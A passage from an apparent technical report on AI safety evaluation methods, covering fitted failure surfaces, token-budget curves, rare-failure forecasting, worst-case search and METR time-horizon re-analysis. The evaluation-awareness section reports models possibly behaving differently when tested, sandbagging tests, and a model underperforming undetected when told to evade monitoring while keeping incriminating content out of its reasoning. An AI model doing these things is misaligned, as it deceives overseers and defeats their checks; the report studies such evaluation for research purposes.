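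These crossing points form the boundary of the acceptable configurations, which is more useful for judging a margin than the eight scores. The scores show that the assistant fails with tools in 70-message conversations, but the boundary shows that ending conversations before 32 messages would make the product acceptable, and that losing the system prompt would lower that limit by 12 messages. The boundary also expresses the margin in conversation length, which the deployer controls. If typical conversations have 30 messages, a small change in how people use the product could push them over the limit.

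The position of the boundary depends on the shape assumed between the two tested lengths. If the failure rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the length instead of the length itself, the crossing points move to 20 and 14 messages. Both versions give the same predictions at 10 and 70 messages, so the existing runs can't show which is closer. A run of 2,000 cases at 40 messages with tools and the system prompt usually would, because the version based on length predicts 6.0% there and the version based on its logarithm predicts 7.6%.

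### Letting the data choose the shape

A Gaussian process is a more flexible kind of surface. It assumes that configurations with similar settings have similar failure rates, without fixing a formula for the whole range. Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, use a common measure of similarity, the squared-exponential covariance:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²)

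The covariance is high when two configurations x and x′ are close. The length scale ℓᵢ sets how quickly it falls as setting i changes, and σ² is the variance of the surface before any testing. If the length scale for conversation length is 20 messages, results from conversations that differ by 10 messages have a correlation of 0.88, and results from conversations that differ by 60 messages have almost none.

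For an untested configuration x*, the predicted mean and variance are

mean = m + k*ᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*

In this formula, y contains the measured results and m is the prior mean. K contains the covariances between tested configurations, with sampling noise added on the diagonal, and k* contains their covariances with the new configuration. The prediction therefore depends mostly on nearby results. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) note in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* that the variance is larger further from the tested points, which a polynomial with a constant error term doesn't capture. In the example, noise-free tests at 10 and 70 messages would reduce the standard deviation at 40 messages by only 11%. A Gaussian process with that length scale would therefore give a very wide interval where the straight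 line placed the boundary.

Francom and Nachtsheim suggest 10 to 100 runs per setting for a Gaussian process, so ten settings would take 100 to 1,000 runs. This can still be far fewer runs than a direct method needs. On their materials model, a different type of fitted surface built from 1,000 runs gave the same main and total sensitivity indices as a direct method with two million. An AI evaluator would also need enough cases in each run to control the noise.

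An evaluator who only needs to know which configurations exceed the limit can save runs by concentrating on the boundary, which statisticians call level-set estimation. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) describes the goal as finding where a function exceeds a threshold, without capturing its precise shape everywhere. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) describes a method that classifies each candidate as above, below or undetermined, and tests next where the classification is hardest. With a predicted rate μ, a standard deviation s and a limit L, the probability that a configuration exceeds the limit is Φ((μ − L)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A configuration predicted at 4.3% with a standard deviation of 1 point has a 24% chance of exceeding a 5% limit, so it is worth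 testing on more cases. One predicted at 9.8% with the same standard deviation is almost certainly over the limit, so more cases there would add little.

Other fields use these methods for safety questions. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) applies them to early cancer trials. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to the function that separates failure from safe operation in an engineered system.

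As of October 2026, there appears to be no published AI safety evaluation that fits a full surface over several test settings and uses it to judge a margin. The closest work fits surfaces over the inputs to one system or over a model's weights. *ProEval* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to estimate the probability that a test input belongs to the failure region, and *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) maps how a model's safety changes as its weights vary. AI evaluators do publish curves over a single setting, mainly the token budget.

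### Success against token budget

A token budget caps how much text a model can process before the test stops. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has the most detailed curves, covering up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, came from earlier AISI tests, with ten models on one and five on the other.

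In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. It could submit answers repeatedly, and when its working memory filled up, a summary replaced the earlier material. The curve is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score in attempt i, κᵢ is the number of tokens used when the attempt first reached that score, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if that happened within t tokens and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget for no extra money. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, also favours comparisons that impose the lower budget on a completed run afterwards.

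A curve built this way cannot fall, because a later mistake doesn't cancel an earlier success. That suits a test of what an attacker who can check each attempt could do, but it overstates the model's performance for a user who takes its last answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Mean gain beyond typical (points) | Curves still rising at the largest budget |
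|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| Short cyber tasks | not given | 50 million | not given | all ten models |
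| The Last Ones (cyber range) | not given | 100 million | not given | three of five models |

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, and reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported no completions. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in AISI's cyber-range study improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 59% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.

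The results of the newer analysis by McFadyen and colleagues are more mixed. Of the five models, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview had done so at a high but incomplete score. AISI reported in May 2026 that this newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With only 10 attempts, the 95% interval for 6 successes runs from 26% to 88%.

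McFadyen and colleagues decide whether a curve is still rising from its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 counts as a plateau. This rule is presented as a descriptive convention and should be read as one. A slope of 1 is a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens. On The Last Ones, with five attempts of 32 steps each, one extra step adds 0.6 points, so a single late step in one attempt is enough to make a model's curve count as rising.

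Using more tokens improves performance on some benchmarks but not others. On HealthBench, the performance of all six models levelled off within the typical budget. *Beyond Success Rate* found that a larger budget raised success on an offensive security benchmark but did not meaningfully improve it on a defensive one. Testing on one benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing the token budget for another.

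### What a rising curve says about the margin

If a capability curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do with a larger budget. AISI and OpenAI both recommend describing it that way. Such a score can show that a model has crossed a limit, but not that it is below one. For someone with a larger budget, the margin between the model's score and the limit could be smaller than measured, or negative.

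AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose the limit is a 40% success rate. At 50 million tokens, the model appears to be 10 points below it. If success keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of the budget, it reaches the limit at about 180 million tokens. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches it at about 100 million, and a curve that levels off at 30% never reaches it. At 1 billion tokens, the three curves predict 53%, 75% and 30%. The evaluator can't choose between them using data from below 50 million tokens unless they already differ there, and AISI lists forecasting high-budget results from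 lower-budget runs as an open problem.

A decision-maker can avoid extrapolating by stating the largest budget that matters. If the claim concerns attackers who can use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the score at 50 million is what matters, regardless of the curve's slope. But the budget has to be realistic. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 each on average, so most attackers could afford several times as many tokens, and falling prices will keep raising that number.

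A larger token budget also allows more attempts. If a model had a 5% chance of solving each task with 2 million tokens, 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time, using the same number of tokens as one 50-million-token run. But the same 5% average could come from a model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, and repeated attempts would then gain nothing. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over several attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment. The token budget therefore combines two settings, the length of each attempt and the number of attempts, and a curve over one of them shows only a slice of the response surface.

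The token budget also matters when a limit is stated as a task length. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's short cyber tasks, it rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, so they would exceed an 8-hour limit only at the larger budget.

A flat curve is better evidence than a rising one that the model has reached its ceiling, but it isn't proof. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of the model's memory can all produce a plateau. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges when the harness summarised earlier work to preserve it, so a curve from a harness without that feature could level off too early.

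### Where the fitted surface goes wrong

Categorical settings are the hardest to fit, because no number describes how far one judge model or scaffold is from another. The evaluator can fit a separate surface for each, but this multiplies the number of runs. *AutoODD* (2025), a method for finding failures, avoids this problem for text descriptions by turning them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. But texts with similar meanings can still produce different results. A smooth surface over the embeddings of Zhang's judge instructions would probably treat the large gaps in results between near-identical wordings as noise and predict a value in between.

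Smooth surfaces also hide abrupt changes. Suppose the assistant's harness deletes the oldest messages, including the system prompt, once a conversation passes 15 messages. The failure rate could jump to 9% at that point, but a straight line between the results at 10 and 70 messages would still put the boundary at 32. The deployer would then approve conversations of 16 to 31 messages, even though their failure rate is well over the limit. The best protection is knowing how the harness works, because the evaluator can then test on either side of the cut-off.

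A surface also describes only one version of a model. Newer models in the AISI data generally gained more from large budgets, so the curve changed shape as well as moving up. AISI also says newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator therefore can't safely estimate a new model's surface by adding a constant to the old one. The old boundary is still a sensible place to start testing the new model, as long as the evaluator also runs some configurations far from it.

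## Rare failures and worst settings

An AI system can have a low average failure rate across a wide range of tested settings and still be dangerous. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of ordinary size but happen every day once millions of people use the system. Others happen mainly in settings that ordinary users seldom reach but that a user who wants the failure will look for.

### How small chances add up

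If each query has the same probability p of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a p of one in a million.

| Queries | Expected harmful responses | Chance of at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63 |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995 |

If a model fails once in a million queries, an evaluator who runs 1,000 queries will almost certainly see no failures, while a service that handles a million queries a day will produce about one a day. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million cases without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and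 10⁻⁹. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), events that developers never saw in testing can be expected to become prominent in deployment.

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model whose refusals are likely to break down on only one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but a deployment with ten billion prompts would include about a hundred.

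A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives the harmful response, even to a request that any evaluator would include. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

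| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response (%) | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The responses were labelled by a judge model, and even a very good judge will make some mistakes over 10,000 responses per request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 on average, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if the model never complied. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, so the judge's error rate was probably lower, at least on Olmo's responses, but some of the increase in the table could still come from the judge's mistakes.

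### Forecasting from the highest values

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate risks at deployment scale from a much smaller test, even one that found no failures, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start by replacing the yes-or-no result for each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour being tested. If a model complies with a query once in 1,000 attempts, a single response will nearly always look safe, but the query's elicitation probability of 0.1% distinguishes it from one the model never complies with.

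Most of the risk usually comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the next step is to study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n meets or exceeds. Q(1,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 queries. An evaluator with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) directly but has to extrapolate to get Q(100,000).

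To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the pattern named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, then falls along a straight line:

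ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, which they convert back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ for n = 1,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, and on this line each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds again.

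| Queries (n) | Forecast highest elicitation probability | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ | about 1 in 60 |

The worst query in a test of 1,000 would work about once in 10,000 attempts, while the worst in a deployment of 100,000 would work about once in 60.

The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability pᵢ is above a chosen threshold, and of the chance that at least one response in the deployment shows the behaviour. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit it.

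### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, so the longest forecasts were for 900 times as many queries as the test. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model to all the results in each test instead of only the highest ten.

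The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the straight-line method | Error of the log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

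The straight-line method is clearly better, but an error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by about 3.5 powers of ten or more on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong. It underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Overestimating is the safer error, but the tendency to do so is still a bias.

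Most of these results concern the probability of one specific sentence, which Jones and colleagues could calculate exactly from the model's word probabilities. A real user would accept any wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled responses repeatedly and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases.

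In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, which deployers control. They generated 100,000 prompts for assistants in different fields and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would increase its own power. When no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the log-normal model. An evaluator could use the same method on other settings that have thousands of variants, though answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model does with real tools.

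Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes deployment queries are of the same kind as the test queries, so it doesn't cover adversaries who adapt or users who find new uses for the model. They also acknowledge that the forecasts depend on only ten results and lack uncertainty estimates, which they leave to later work. The lack of uncertainty estimates is a serious problem for a safety margin. If the limit is 5% and the forecast is 0.1%, an error of average size would use up the entire margin.

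### When the test lacks a kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast for another 2,050 that was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

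They divide the error into three main parts:

forecast error = noise + curvature − missing inputs

The noise comes from which queries happen to be in the test, and it tends to push the forecast too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. The curvature term is positive if scores beyond the test grow more slowly than the straight line and negative if they grow faster. The last term appears when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks, and it always lowers the forecast.

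This may explain why forecasts were too low on real prompts, though they were usually too high in the original study. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a substance from the same instructions, so their query sets were probably more uniform than real traffic. The invented assistant could have the same problem. If long conversations with tools made up 0.1% of its use, 61% of tests with 500 conversations would include none. A line fitted to the other conversations would not help predict the 9% failure rate.

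Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst results easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They point out that this training could lower a model's risk score without making it safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in the training.

### Measuring rare responses with fewer runs

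Forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and repeated sampling is an expensive way to get them. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter a copy of the model so that harmful responses become more common, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of xᵢ under the original and altered models. A harmful response that is 100 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as one-hundredth of a failure.

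Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 responses from plain sampling would contain no failures about 95% of the time. But their method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

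Because these estimates take less compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much wording matters. They had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful response was 0.02% in the original wording and 45% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the same request in other words.

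Angell and colleagues then used 30% of these rewordings to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, with good results. This was much easier than Jones and colleagues' test, because the larger group was only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller and a random split puts rewordings of the same requests in both.

### Deciding which prompts to repeat

An evaluator who can't run every prompt thousands of times has to choose which prompts to run more often. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026) tests whether the first few responses can guide that choice. It collected five responses to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test organised by risk category, and then a separate set of 150 responses to each prompt. It counts a prompt as a "hidden failure" if none of the five responses is unsafe but at least one of the 150 is.

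| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt (%) | 7.50 | 0.63 |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt (%) | 7.54 | 0.63 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth (%) | 25.4 | 18.7 |

The average rate barely moved, while the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma.

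The ranking came from a classifier trained on the prompts' wording and the outcomes of the first five responses. The top-ranked tenth of the apparently safe prompts contained 2.5 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as a random tenth would, and 1.9 times as many of Gemma's. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by similarity to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well (2.4 and 1.7 times).

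Choosing a tenth of the prompts at random and running each 150 times is a weak alternative, though. The same budget would cover 15 more runs of every apparently safe prompt, which the study doesn't test. For a prompt that fails 2% of the time, 15 runs have a 26% chance of finding a failure. The ranking method has about a 24% chance if the prompt has the average 25% chance of ranking in Qwen's top tenth. For a prompt that fails 0.5% of the time, the chances are 7% with 15 runs and 13% with the ranking method, so the ranking is most useful for rarer failures.

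The study warns that its ranking doesn't certify safety, and about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking. The judge is another weakness, since a human who checked 200 responses disagreed with 19% of its "unsafe" labels. One wrong "unsafe" label among a prompt's 150 responses is enough to produce a false hidden failure. The study also doesn't show that the ranking works for other kinds of prompt or after the configuration changes.

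### Searching for the worst configuration

In a worst-case search, the tester looks for the configuration with the highest failure rate instead of sampling configurations from ordinary use. The tester first states which settings the adversary controls and sets a budget for the search, such as a number of runs. The tester then uses the result of each run to choose the next configuration. Finally, the tester reruns the worst configuration on fresh cases to rule out a fluke, and reports its failure rate and the search budget.

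If an adversary controls all three of the invented assistant's settings, the relevant failure rate is 12%. A simple search for it runs the base case, tries each single change, keeps the change with the highest failure rate, and then tries adding the remaining changes. This search finds the 12% rate on its seventh run. A tester who could do only four runs would have reported a maximum of 3%.

The maximum found is a lower bound on the true maximum because the tested configurations are only some of the ones the adversary can reach:

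max f(s) over tested configurations ≤ max f(s) over all reachable configurations

A larger budget can only raise the left-hand side. A worst-case search, like a one-at-a-time sweep, can therefore disprove a safety claim, but finding no breach only weakly supports one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, likewise notes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

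The maximum also doesn't measure how often the worst configuration occurs. Under the original guess about the assistant's use, the 12% configuration accounts for 0.6% of conversations. If it accounted for 60% of them, or none, the search would still return 12%. Jones and colleagues note that optimising for failures can find cases too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. OpenAI recommends testing the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, since a search with too large a budget can overstate the risk.

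A model is more likely to fail at least once as attackers make more attempts, so it helps to report results for several numbers of attempts. For one of its tests with simulated attackers, OpenAI plots Astra's success rate against the number of attempts, counting a success only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would succeed 99% of the time against one attempt and 37% of the time against 100. Real attackers learn from earlier attempts, so the curve could fall faster.

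Evaluators have to measure how often a model fails separately from its worst-case performance, because a developer could improve either one without changing the other. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used the new model to replay a representative sample of recent conversations and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially break its harassment policy. The same card also gives a worst-case score against simulated attackers.

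### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. If it behaves differently as a result, its belief about whether it is being tested is a setting like any other, because it changes the failure rate while the model stays the same. Evaluators can't fully vary this setting, since they can make a test more realistic but can't make the model believe it is in real use. They also usually learn what the model believes only if it says so in its written reasoning.

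OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling it that high scores might lead its developers to remove capabilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6% and 100%, so it showed little sign of sandbagging. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with this incentive, and in none of the comparison samples. The model may have done well because it has no tendency to sandbag, or because it suspected that the incentive was a trap. The comparison can't show which, because adding the incentive also made the model suspect a test more often.

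The size of the possible error depends on how often the model recognises the test. If that happens in a share w of cases, the measured failure rate is

y = w × f_test + (1 − w) × f_real

where f_test is the failure rate when the model recognises the test and f_real is the rate when it doesn't. In the worst case the model never fails when it recognises the test, and then f_real = y/(1 − w). With a measured rate of 2% and w = 52%, f_real could be as high as 4.2%, just within a 5% limit. With w = 90%, it could be 20%.

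This calculation needs a reliable value for w, and evaluators may be losing their only way to estimate it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found test awareness in 16% of samples for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. The model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. OpenAI says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform without the monitors detecting it. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes a statement that test awareness was so common in Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

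Evaluation awareness affects every tested range. Sweeps, grids, random samples, fitted surfaces, forecasts and worst-case searches all rely on behaviour in tests, so adding configurations or cases doesn't remove the error it causes. It can also distort comparisons within the range. If a long conversation with working tools looks more like real use than a short one without them, its higher failure rate may be partly due to the model no longer suspecting a test, rather than to the tools and length. Tests could also overstate failure rates if a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does things it would never do in real use.

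Replaying real work is a partial remedy. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took coding sessions from its own staff, had the new model continue them, and simulated the responses of outside tools. Another model, asked to pick the original session from a pair, was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The monitoring system rated 0.01% of GPT-5.5's continuations at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none at 4. But a replay covers only configurations that people have already used, so it can't include a tool introduced with the release or a setting that an adversary has yet to try.

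## Published evaluations run or analysed again

An evaluator who designs a tested range decides alone which alternatives to test, and can easily leave out the one that matters. When somebody re-analyses a published evaluation, or repeats it with different software or tasks, the alternatives come from choices that real evaluators made or argued for. A re-analysis keeps the model's original responses and changes the calculation, as a specification curve does. A repetition collects new responses, so it can also change the harness, the tasks or the judge.

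### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes time horizons like the one AISI reports for its cyber tasks. The 50% horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

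The current test suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals complete most of them under timed conditions, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

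P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 20 similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit. For the confidence interval, it resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve each time.

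Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. This curve is so shallow that doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. Small changes in the results therefore change the horizon a lot. If the model succeeded five percentage points more often on 12-hour tasks and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would rise by about 40%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the published 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

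A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that included the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Analysing the same runs differently

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* then examined how much other choices in METR's analysis mattered. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, so its estimate depended most on assumptions about the longest tasks in the suite. The estimates for most other models changed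 less.

One choice is which tasks to include. METR has published the statements and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks, and a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it lowers the estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop comes almost entirely from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, where Opus 4.5 had managed 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, the private-only figure leaves out a real strength, but a careful evaluator could still have published it as the base case.

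Another choice is how to treat errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that appear longest probably do so because their lengths are overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. METR corrected for this with a technique called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added extra noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve many times and modelled the change as

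noisy horizon / observed horizon = exp(bλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already there. Setting λ to −1 then estimates what the horizon would be without any noise. For Opus 4.6 the result is 7 hours 38 minutes.

This correction is very uncertain because METR found a trend by adding noise to the data, then extended that trend into a range where nobody can collect data. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the simulated horizons rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

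The shape of the curve is also a matter of judgement. METR tried about ten alternatives to its standard formula, and the 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. Some alternatives assume that a model has a small chance of failing even trivial tasks, others use a different function, and several follow the data without any fixed formula. To compare them, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models gave the most accurate predictions.

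METR also combined several of these choices, which few re-analyses do. The table gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 in hours. For the last three curves, the uncorrected values are back-calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
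| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling on success | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with a common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

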